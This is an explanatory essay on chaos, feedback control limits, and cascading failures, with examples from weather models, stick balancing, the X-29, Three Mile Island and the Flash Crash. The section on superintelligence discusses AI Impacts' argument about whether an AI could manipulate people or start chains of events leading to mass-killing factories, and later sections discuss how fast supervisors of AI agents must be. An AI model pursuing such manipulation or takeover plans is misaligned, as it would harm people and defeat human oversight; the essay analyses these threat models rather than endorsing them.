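*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from running nine machine-learned weather models for two simulated years. The most stable models, Aurora and SFNO, followed the seasonal cycle throughout, although no model can forecast a particular day that far ahead. When started from random noise, they still produced realistic weather, and each run took a different course. In another test, Aurora was started with the weather of 1 January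 but with the date set to 1 June, and within days it was producing June weather.

Even when a chaotic system has predictable averages, a model can estimate them badly. Among the nine models, FourCastNet produced runaway values after eight or nine days, and Pangu-Weather stopped reproducing the seasons and settled into an unchanging state. In some chaotic systems, the averages themselves are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Averages also change when someone changes the system's rules, as the pond's average would if r changed.

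Whether an average is enough depends on the decision. Xu and colleagues reason that if farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate, and forecasts stay that accurate for only ten days, investing in monthly or quarterly forecasts would be worthless. This is true of forecasts for a particular day, but a farmer choosing which crop to plant may only need to know whether the season will be drier than usual.

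### How small nudges control a chaotic system

The sensitivity that ruins forecasts also means small actions can have large effects. *Controlling Chaos*, a 1990 paper by Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke, turned this into a general method. A chaotic system typically has many states, or repeating cycles of states, in which it would remain forever if nothing disturbed it. These states and cycles are unstable, so the system always leaves them, but it keeps coming back near them. The controller chooses one, waits until the system comes close and then makes small corrections to keep it there.

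The pond is also chaotic at r = 3.9, and this leaves the owner room to raise r slightly. Above r = 4, the population could exceed the pond's capacity. Suppose the owner wants the same number of fish every year. The population stays constant when x = r x(1 − x), which gives x = 1 − 1/r, or 0.744. If the population starts slightly off this value, the deviation is multiplied by about 2 − r, or −1.9, the next year. A surplus of 0.01 becomes a shortage of 0.019, then a surplus of 0.035, and after five years the population is 0.27 away from the target.

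The owner can change r slightly by giving the fish more or less food. Near the target, changing r by a small amount Δr changes next year's population by x(1 − x)Δr, or about 0.19Δr. If this year's deviation is δ, next year's deviation is therefore approximately

−1.9δ + 0.19Δr

This is zero when Δr is about 10δ. To cancel a surplus of 0.01, the owner raises r by about 0.1, from 3.9 to 4.0, for one year. The formula is an approximation, so a deviation of about −0.0008 remains. Lowering r by 0.008 the following year brings the population within 0.00003 of the target.

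The owner never has to forecast more than one year ahead. The owner also doesn't need to know the equation, and can instead use past records of the population to estimate how quickly small deviations grow and how much feeding changes them. Once the population is at the target, it would stay there by itself if nothing disturbed it, so the corrections become tiny, although new disturbances will require more of them. The heater in the earlier example, by contrast, has to keep working against the cold outdoors.

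If the owner can change r by at most 0.1, control can't begin until the population comes within about 0.01 of the target. If the owner can change r by only 0.01, the population must come within about 0.001, and the wait is about ten times longer. A controller that can make only small changes may therefore run out of time before the population gets close enough.

Engineers have used the same sensitivity in spaceflight. The path of a spacecraft under the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun can be chaotic, and a small change in course before it passes the Moon can produce a large change afterwards. In 1982 NASA began redirecting ISEE-3, a satellite it had launched to study the solar wind. Controllers used small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to send it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner, and in September 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. They tracked the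 spacecraft and corrected its course between passes, so errors did not build up over the whole journey.

Nobody can control the weather in this way, even though a small push today may change next month's storms. To choose the right push, the controller would have to know the state of the atmosphere and calculate the effect of each possible one. Errors can also grow in a vast number of ways, many of which the controller would have to detect and correct. Controlling a chaotic system can take very little force, but the controller has to learn about the system's state at least as fast as chaos makes old measurements useless.

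### Does chaos limit what a superintelligence could do?

Heninger and Johnson wrote for AI Impacts, which researches the future of artificial intelligence. They argue that chaos limits some of the abilities of a superintelligence, which they define as an agent with unlimited intelligence and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. Planning requires predicting the consequences of a plan, and no amount of intelligence improves predictions beyond the prediction horizon. Extra intelligence should therefore bring diminishing returns in chaotic domains.

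AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn as children to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't do any better. Computers have shown that chess can be played far better than humans play it. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. AI Impacts also rejects stories in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice and so starts a long chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. Such a plan would depend at some point on a chaotic process that nobody could have predicted.

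The argument may also apply to human brains. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons can amplify errors in less than a second, so even the most accurate possible copy of a chaotic brain would soon stop matching the original. If so, a superintelligence could not manipulate people by simulating exactly how they would respond to every possible message. But Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is unclear whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or how much its chaos affects behaviour.

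The weakest part of the argument is the step from prediction to skill. Heninger's 12-bounce calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch, but a pinball player acts repeatedly. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, steady it and aim for ramps that score points and return it safely. Heninger describes this strategy and takes it as evidence that skill is limited, because players have to avoid the chaotic parts of the table. But it also shows that someone can play extremely well without being able to predict 12 bounces. The calculation doesn't limit the score of a player who rarely lets the ball bounce that many times.

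An agent that cannot avoid chaos may be able to suppress it, as the pond owner does. Fast reactions can replace foresight, because an error corrected at once has little time to grow. The agent may also be able to change the system. Someone allowed to open the pinball machine could guide a steel ball with a magnet and would no longer need to predict its bounces. Finally, an agent competing with people only needs to do better than they do, and chaos limits them too. AI Impacts accepts part of this reply. It notes that a machine could beat human pinball players by reacting faster or keeping the ball out of the most chaotic areas, and it doubts that people helped by narrower AI systems could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

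Manipulation may not require exact prediction either. Advertisers can measure which of two advertisements sells more without knowing what any particular customer will do. Heninger and Johnson could answer that the statistics of human behaviour may also change unpredictably, which would make this kind of influence less reliable over long periods. An agent that kept measuring people's responses could adapt to some of these changes, but it would lack the precise, long-term control over an individual that Heninger and Johnson have in mind.

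How much chaos limits an agent therefore depends largely on how often the agent can observe the results of its actions and correct them. The AI in the story about the remark acts once and must foresee everything that follows, so its plan can't reliably extend past the prediction horizon. An agent that can check its progress every hour needs to predict only the next hour. The same is true of people trying to control a machine, whether or not the machine is chaotic.

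## Feedback that is too slow or too coarse

Frequent correction can make up for poor prediction, but only if the controller has enough different responses, gets enough information about the system's state and acts soon enough. A controller that falls below the minimum for one of these requirements cannot compensate by exceeding it for the others.

### Too few responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the study of control in machines and living things, proposed the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities. Under the law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances demand.

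Suppose a machine cuts metal rods, and each night its blade drifts by −1, 0 or +1 mm. In the morning the operator can turn a dial to shift the blade by −1, 0 or +1 mm. The table gives the resulting error in rod length, in millimetres.

| Overnight drift | Dial at −1 | Dial at 0 | Dial at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

With all three settings, the operator can get an error of 0 every day. If the dial loses its middle setting, the operator can still cancel a drift of −1 or +1, but after a night without drift every rod will be 1 mm too long or too short. If the dial sticks in one position, the rods will come out in three different lengths. In general, if each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, as in every column of the table, a controller with R responses to D disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes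 below D/R.

The number of responses needed to handle the disturbances also depends on the chosen limits. If customers accept an error of 1 mm, a dial stuck at 0 is good enough. Extra responses help only if the controller can tell which one to use, so three settings don't help an operator who cannot see which way the blade has drifted.

The thermostat in the earlier example can only switch the heating on or off, yet it copes with widely varying weather because it acts repeatedly. Ten successive choices between on and off allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns of heating. The rate at which a controller can make informed choices therefore limits what it can do over time. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, express this limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A controller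 that has received n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of action.

### Too little information

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to control an unstable system, which moves ever further from its desired state unless a controller keeps correcting it. Engineers divide the system's deviation into modes, which are patterns that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor per time step. If λᵢ is the factor for mode i, the controller needs R bits per step, where

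R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

The sum includes only the modes that grow, because the others die out without help. A system with one mode that doubles each step, one that quadruples and one that halves therefore needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. (In the discussion of chaos, λ was an exponential rate. Here it is the growth factor itself.)

Researchers have proved versions of the theorem with several definitions of the data rate. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015) note in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* that all of these definitions lead to the same threshold. No feedback rule can stabilise the system at a data rate below this threshold.

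Suppose a cart's distance from its target doubles every second unless a controller corrects it, and the controller can locate the cart to within an interval 1 mm wide. A second later, the interval is 2 mm wide. One bit of feedback identifies which half the cart is in, which narrows the interval to 1 mm again. One bit a second is therefore just enough to stop the interval from growing, as long as nothing else disturbs the cart.

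Now suppose the controller gets only one yes-or-no answer every two seconds, or half a bit a second. In two seconds the interval widens fourfold, and the answer only halves it, so the uncertainty doubles every two seconds. After 20 seconds it has grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, from 1 mm to about 1 m. Even if the controller centres this interval on the target, the cart may be up to half a metre away. With no information at all, the interval would be about 1 km wide.

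Real systems are also subject to new disturbances, which is why the rate has to exceed the threshold. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, studied a controller that receives one message from a fixed list at each step. If the error grows by a factor *a* per step, the list needs more than *a* messages. Two messages, or one bit, are enough for any factor below 2, but at exactly 2 the controller needs three.

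The one-bit controller can be very simple. If the disturbances are limited in size, it needs to know only which side of the target the error is on. When each step brings a disturbance of at most B, this controller eventually keeps the error within

B/(1 − a/2)

and no other one-bit controller can guarantee better. If B is 1 mm, the error stays within 4 mm when a = 1.5, within 20 mm when a = 1.9 and within 200 mm when a = 1.99. The system is stable in all three cases, but if the job requires staying within 10 mm, one bit per step stops being enough at a = 1.8. The data-rate theorem gives the point at which errors grow without limit, and useful control usually ends earlier.

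An unusually large disturbance would defeat this simple controller by pushing the error outside the assumed range. Kostina and colleagues solved this by occasionally using a bit to check whether the error is still in that range. If it is not, the controller stops making corrections and searches exponentially larger ranges until it finds the error, then brings the error back down. One bit per step is enough to recover from a temporary loss of control, provided that extreme disturbances are rare and the controller can make corrections of any size.

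In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that the system is linear, so doubling a deviation doubles its effect, and that the designer knows the growth factors. It assumes that a sensor measures the state perfectly and that messages arrive without errors or delays. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Kostina and colleagues, for instance, extended their result to fixed delays and to channels that lose a small fraction of messages.

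Kawan and Yüksel explain that the same formula works for nonlinear systems near a single steady state, with the growth factors measured there. In the chaotic fish pond, a small deviation from the target population grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so the owner needs more than log₂ 1.9 ≈ 0.93 bits a year. An annual survey that showed only whether there were too many or too few fish would provide one bit, which is just enough. Far from the target, the growth factor at the steady state is a poor measure of how much information the owner needs.

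Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, drop the assumption of perfect measurement. A sensor may be noisy or distorted, and may lose information before it is transmitted. They prove that, whatever the sensor, controlling the system still requires measurements that provide at least Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step about the unstable modes. For some types of sensor, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the information provided. If that limit is below the threshold, they can reject the sensor without trying to design a controller for it.

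Meeting the threshold is not always enough. Suppose a sensor narrows a vehicle's position to two places 10 m apart. Only one bit of uncertainty remains, but a controller that uses the midpoint as its estimate will be wrong by 5 m. Li and colleagues therefore add an allowance for this ambiguity to the rate that guarantees success. The allowance is zero for some common sensors, including linear ones with bell-shaped noise.

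Many systems have several controllers that each see only part of the system. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, conjectures that a similar threshold applies to them: information must reach the agents' actions at least as fast as the system's uncertainty grows. Dubnov has not proved this, and tested only a related idea on a simulated four-limbed walker. Each limb received a measurement of either its own force or, when measurements were shared, the other limbs' forces. When one limb failed, the walker strayed about 31% less from its route with shared measurements. When only a weak central guidance signal failed, sharing made almost no difference.

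The experiment is useful mainly for distinguishing between how much information a message could carry, how much of it changes what the recipient does, and how much the system requires. A supervisor may receive thousands of lines of logs a minute, but only the information that affects the supervisor's decisions counts towards control. The experiment did not measure whether the walker was above or below any threshold.

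### Too long a delay

A controller with plenty of information may still act too late. Balancing a stick on a fingertip is a standard example, because the stick is unstable and anyone can try it. The person sees how far the stick is leaning and how fast it is tipping, and moves the hand to correct it after a reaction delay of τ seconds. For small angles, the stick's motion follows

φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ)

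where φ is the angle from the vertical, φ′ is the speed at which it changes and φ″ is its acceleration. The person chooses p and d, the strengths of the corrections for angle and speed. The term aφ is the effect of gravity, which tips the stick faster the further it leans. For a uniform stick of length L, a = 3g/(2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so short sticks fall faster than long ones.

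If p is less than a, the correction is too weak to overcome gravity. If p is too large, the stick sways more and more widely, because each correction is a response to where the stick was τ seconds ago. At the border between settling down and swaying ever more widely, the stick sways steadily at some frequency ω. Putting this steady motion into the equation gives

p = (a + ω²) cos(ωτ) ≈ a + ω²(1 − aτ²/2)

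where the approximation holds for slow swaying. A workable p has to be above a and below this border. That is possible only if aτ² is less than 2, because otherwise the border is below a. Faster swaying leaves no extra room. Substituting a = 3g/(2L) gives the shortest stick that this kind of controller can balance:

L = 3gτ²/4

*Instability and Information* (2015) uses 0.2 seconds as a realistic human delay, which gives a stick length of about 29 cm. Because the length grows with the square of the delay, someone who takes twice as long to react needs a stick four times as long.

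The task gets harder well before it becomes impossible. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and the best choice of d, someone balancing a 1 m stick can set p up to 48% above the minimum. The range falls to 8% with a 50 cm stick and to less than 1% with a 35 cm stick, and at 29 cm no setting works.

Suppose someone with a delay of 0.2 seconds is balancing a 50 cm stick, for which the longest workable delay is 0.26 seconds. If they have to watch the stick through a video link that adds 0.1 seconds, their delay becomes 0.3 seconds and no choice of p and d will keep the stick up. The stick, the hand and gravity are unchanged, but the added delay has made the system uncontrollable for this kind of controller. Removing the video link makes it controllable again, though the stick may already have fallen.

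In *Virtual stick balancing* (2019), Kovacs, Milton and Insperger tested the formula on 27 people, who used a computer mouse to balance sticks on a screen. The participants' reaction delay averaged 0.27 seconds, the equipment added about 0.12 seconds, and the researchers added up to 0.3 seconds more. They counted a stick as balanced if the participant kept it within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. For most participants, the length of the shortest stick they could balance grew roughly in proportion to the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts.

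Everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum. The formula assumes perfect corrections, and in the model an error of 10% in p alone more than doubles the minimum length. They had also practised for only ten minutes before the tests.

Experts, however, can balance real sticks shorter than the formula's minimum. In *Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs*, Milton, Meyer and colleagues (2016) measured a delay of 0.23 seconds in expert balancers, for which the formula gives a minimum length of 39 cm. The experts kept a 32 cm stick up for four minutes. Milton and colleagues explain this with an internal model, which lets the balancer use past observations and recent hand movements to predict where the stick is now. Insperger and Milton (2017) also argue that the results point to prediction, because delayed feedback alone would have failed.

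People do not seem to use prediction in every version of stick balancing. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, where the stick could fall only to the left or right, people relied on ordinary delayed feedback. Prediction may be necessary only when the balancer lacks a lot of sensory information. For example, someone balancing a stick on a fingertip has trouble seeing it lean slightly towards or away from their body.

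The longer the delay, the more a controller must rely on an estimate of what has happened since its last measurement. A slow controller with a good model of the stick can balance it where feedback alone would fail, but errors in the model make the controller respond to a lean that does not exist.

According to *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), the weight of a stick barely affects how hard it is to balance, so a 20 kg gym bar is no harder than a light stick. Looking at a point below the tip makes the task much harder, even harder than balancing a shorter stick while watching its tip. A controller can therefore fail because it observes the wrong part of a system it could otherwise control.

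A stick above the minimum length can still fall, but the fall may be predictable. In *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, Debnath, Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded two people balancing a 57 cm pole, who averaged 31 and 25 seconds. A neural network trained on simulated falls and a small amount of real data correctly forecast 60–70% of the real falls up to 2.35 seconds ahead. This is about ten times the human reaction delay, so the warning might give someone time to catch the pole. But even with this warning, the balancer may not know which movement would prevent the fall.

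### Unstable aircraft and reactors

The control engineer Gunter Stein warned about machines of this kind in a 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*. In the published version, Stein (2003) argues that society increasingly relies on automatic control of dangerous systems that depart from their desired state too fast for people to control by hand. He points out that unstable systems are fundamentally harder to control than stable ones, that their controllers have to keep working, and that even with a controller they are stable only within a limited range.

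The controller can correct only a limited range of errors because its strength is limited. Suppose the cart's error doubles each second and the controller can then reduce it by at most 10 mm. An error of 9 mm doubles to 18 mm, which the controller reduces to 8 mm, and over the next three seconds the error falls to 6 mm, 2 mm and then zero. An error of 11 mm doubles to 22 mm, which the controller can reduce only to 12 mm, and the error then rises to 14 mm, 18 mm and keeps growing.

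Stein uses a result by Hendrik Bode to explain why unstable systems are harder to control. Feedback reduces some disturbances but amplifies others, depending on how fast they vary. Bode's integral adds up these effects on a logarithmic scale over all frequencies. The reductions and amplifications balance exactly in a stable system, but in an unstable one amplification exceeds reduction by an amount that depends on how fast the system diverges. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

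Real equipment responds reliably only up to a certain frequency, so there is also limited room for the dirt. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes Stein's estimate of the worst amplification as

M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

Here p is the exponential rate at which the uncontrolled system diverges, unlike the p in the stick equation. Ω₁ is roughly the highest frequency at which the controller performs well, and Ωₐ is the highest at which the equipment responds as intended.

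Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was efficient but so unstable that, without control, a small error in its pitch (the angle of its nose) would have doubled about every 0.12 seconds. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, all in radians per second, M is about 1.7. For a stable aircraft with the same equipment, M would be less than 1.1. The military specification required the X-29 to stay stable even if its control signals lagged by an extra 45 degrees (an eighth of a cycle). M has to be no more than about 1.3 to guarantee this.

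Several teams tried to meet the specification with advanced design software. In the lecture, which Grauer quotes, Stein recalled that they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. They could have learned at the start, from a short calculation with Bode's integral, that the aircraft itself was the problem. They eventually got a less demanding specification, and the two X-29s made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992.

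Grauer, an engineer at NASA, later checked Stein's analysis against detailed models of the aircraft. The models could tolerate an extra lag of 49 degrees in one set of flight conditions, where the aircraft diverged at a rate of 1.5, but only 35 degrees in another, where the rate was 5.1. Grauer confirms the general argument but disputes Stein's explanation of the limit of 40 radians per second. Stein attributed it mainly to vibrations of the airframe, but according to NASA's documents, the slowest of those vibrations is at about 70 radians per second.

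The X-29 also shows that controlling a system can require very little information but a very fast response. By the data-rate theorem, controlling the aircraft's pitch takes about 8.7 bits a second, which is tiny for a computer. But the pitch diverges as fast as a 41 cm stick balanced upright, and the shortest stick that a person with an expert balancer's reaction delay could balance is about 39 cm. A pilot could hardly keep correcting the pitch that quickly throughout a flight while also flying the aircraft, so a computer corrected it 40 times a second.

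Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. At low power, this type of reactor was unstable, because more steam in the cooling water sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. During a test, the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods that slow the reaction. By the time they pressed the emergency button, their strongest response was too slow. The rods needed nearly 20 seconds to move all the way in, their graphite tips at first sped up the reaction in part of the core, and the reactor exploded within about ten seconds.

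### What carries over to human supervisors

The same limits apply to people who supervise fast machines. If an error doubles every second, it will be about a thousand times larger by the time a supervisor who takes ten seconds to notice it and respond can act. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes. Public institutions can face a slower version of the same problem when a technology grows faster than they can write rules for it.

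Slow supervision can be safe, because many machines are stable. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without supervision, and a factory robot that stops after each mistake can safely stay stopped until someone attends to it. People need to find out whether and how quickly uncorrected errors grow before deciding how fast supervision has to be.

Supervisors can also leave the fast corrections to an automatic controller, as the X-29's pilots did. The pilot decided where the aircraft should go and the computer kept it stable, so the pilot only had to control the combined system, which responded more slowly than the aircraft alone. But nobody could take over by hand if the computer failed, so the X-29 had an analog backup system that could also stabilise the aircraft.

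An emergency stop is an adequate response only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. A supervisor who can only let a machine run or stop it may therefore have enough control over a robot on a factory floor, where stopping is safe, but not over an unstable aircraft in flight, because switching off its control system would destroy the aircraft.

The exact numbers do not carry over to a trading firm or to a group of AI agents working on a company's software, because the theorems assume known dynamics. Calculating a minimum data rate or a longest workable delay requires knowing which quantities make up the state, how fast errors in them grow and what each correction does. Nobody has equations that describe this for either system, and the rate at which errors grow may change as a system takes on new tasks.

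The data-rate theorem sets a minimum rate of information that even a controller with perfect knowledge of the system needs, so a supervisor without that knowledge needs at least as much. The theorem also guarantees that control is possible above this minimum, but only if the controller knows how to use the information. Expert balancers can compensate for their delay because they know how a stick falls, but the supervisor of an unfamiliar machine may receive a warning in time and still choose a correction that makes the error worse.

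## Cascades in tightly coupled systems

A supervisor's wrong correction does the most damage in a system where one failure sets off others in a chain called a cascade. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually produce disastrous cascades, however well people run them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling.

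In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. For example, a leaking pipe might drip on the electronics of an unrelated safety device beneath it. In a tightly coupled system, the links between parts are so direct and fast that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable without the other. Perrow's example of tight coupling is a dam, where nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others, but engineers can understand what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a substitute can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, its operators face failures they do not understand and have no time to work out. Perrow called the result a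 normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* points out that the two properties do not cause an accident by themselves. Perrow's claim makes most sense over the long run, as small failures keep happening and some eventually combine.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. *Book Review*, an appraisal of the theory, explains that operators must act promptly and independently to handle unpredictable interactions, but tight coupling requires central control because one operator's actions change what the others have to deal with. An organisation that is good at one tends to be bad at the other. Extra safety devices may not help either, since they add complexity. Princeton University Press' summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where a test of a safety system led to the explosion.

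### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., workers were clearing a blocked filter when water got into the compressed-air lines that operated some of the valves. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, so the reactor began to lose its normal cooling. Emergency pumps started automatically, but maintenance staff had left the valves in their pipes closed two days earlier, and a tag hid one of the warning lamps.

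The reactor's cooling water heated up, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve. Eight seconds into the accident, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction, though the fuel still gave off heat. The pressure fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. Its lamp in the control room still went out, because the lamp showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close.

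The operators therefore did not know that the reactor was losing water. After two minutes, other emergency pumps began to inject more water, but the operators saw the level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. The operators concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the injection, when the reactor actually needed more. Nobody shut off the leak for two hours and 20 minutes. About half of the core melted, although the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material.

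Perrow counted four failures in the first 13 seconds: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading lamp. None was serious by itself, and the operators could not have known how they interacted. *High-reliability organizations*, a blog post on the theory and its critics, quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The case is stronger evidence for complexity than for tight coupling, because the operators lacked understanding more than time. The failures combined within seconds, but for more than an hour the operators could still have saved the core by letting the emergency pumps run.

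### How far a failure spreads

The simplest model of a cascade ignores everything about a system except how readily failures spread. Suppose each failure triggers m others on average, whether these are generators disconnecting, forced sales of shares or errors that one AI agent passes to another. The first failure triggers m more, these trigger m² more, and the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

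as long as m is below 1. The total is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. At m = 1 it has no finite limit, and in a real system a cascade can continue until it runs out of parts.

Suppose a company saves money by shrinking its safety margins a little each year, which raises m, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers. When m rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average cascade grows from 2 failures to 2.5, which hardly anyone would notice. When m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a slightly smaller step, the average grows from 10 to 100. The policy therefore seems harmless for years and becomes dangerous shortly before m reaches the threshold of 1.

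We can learn even less from typical incidents than from the average. If the number of failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events, just over half of all cascades stop after one or two failures even at m = 0.99. But about one in 14 exceeds 100 failures, compared with about one in 60 at m = 0.9 and practically none at m = 0.5. At m = 1.1, above the threshold, 82% of cascades still die out by themselves. Someone who knew m could predict how often large cascades happen, but not whether the next failure will start one.

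Tight coupling raises m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, and shortens the time between rounds of failures. At m = 1.5, the tenth round after the first failure contains about 58 failures on average. If each round takes a day, staff have more than a week to isolate the damage, but if each takes a second, the cascade is over before a human controller can respond effectively. Control then depends on what engineers did beforehand, such as widening margins to lower m or installing barriers that failures cannot cross.

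In real systems, m can change during a cascade. Each failure may put more load on the parts that remain, which makes the next failure more likely. A system can therefore pass the threshold after the cascade has started, and an m estimated from ordinary incidents would be too low.

### Warning signs before the threshold

Measuring m directly is hard, but a system may recover more slowly from small shocks as it nears a threshold. In many systems, the deviation that a shock causes shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, and this factor approaches 1 as the system nears the point where it stops recovering. At a factor of 0.5, the deviation falls below 1% of its original size in 7 steps. At 0.9 this takes 44 steps, and at 0.99 about 460. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so measurements swing more widely and each resembles the last more closely.

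In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using these patterns as warnings. Lei Dai and colleagues (2012) later observed them in laboratory populations of yeast that they pushed towards collapse. Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez, Paul Hines and Christopher Danforth (2012) found that successive frequency measurements on the western North American grid became more alike before the blackout of 10 August 1996.

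Slower recovery from small shocks can show that a system has become more fragile. It cannot be used to predict when the system will collapse, because that also depends on how fast its safety margin is shrinking and when the next large shock arrives. There is no warning if a single shock is large enough to overwhelm a healthy system, or if conditions change faster than anyone can measure the recovery. Historical examples can also exaggerate how well the method works if they were chosen because they ended in collapse. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that could collapse purely by chance, and found that many of the runs that ended in collapse appeared to show warning signs beforehand.

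### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is an edited summary of the joint report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. Buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since early that morning, to $2.65 billion.

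At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

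High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts, but such firms hold few contracts for long. When they began to sell, trading volume rose and the program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but most of these contracts were just changing hands repeatedly. The E-mini, which had already lost about 3% in four minutes, lost another 1.7% in these 15 seconds. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

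The crash did not require any high-frequency program to malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual account records and found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the three previous days. Together with slower market makers, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through until an auction had set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied, then soon began to rise. The company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so the fall must have depended heavily on the shortage of buyers. The timing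 is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, and five seconds is long compared with the fractions of a second in which such a cascade advances, but one event cannot prove the cause.

Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which made things worse. The fall in the E-mini triggered them at about the same time. Each firm sensibly stopped to check its data and risks, but a significant number then withdrew from the market, which left individual shares without buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some as low as one cent and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

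The New York Stock Exchange also paused trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, orders moved to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers. The E-mini's pause had stopped all sales of it because it trades on only one exchange. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed. Regulators responded with a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the E-mini's five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short if major news caused the next fall.

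Investigators may also have missed part of the cause. In 2015, five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation, accusing him of placing large E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers.

### The Iberian blackout

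Grid operators cannot pause a power system, even for five seconds, to reconsider what to do. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m., cutting off more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

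Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less. If the voltage gets too high, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. Those generators then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the equipment disconnects more generators.

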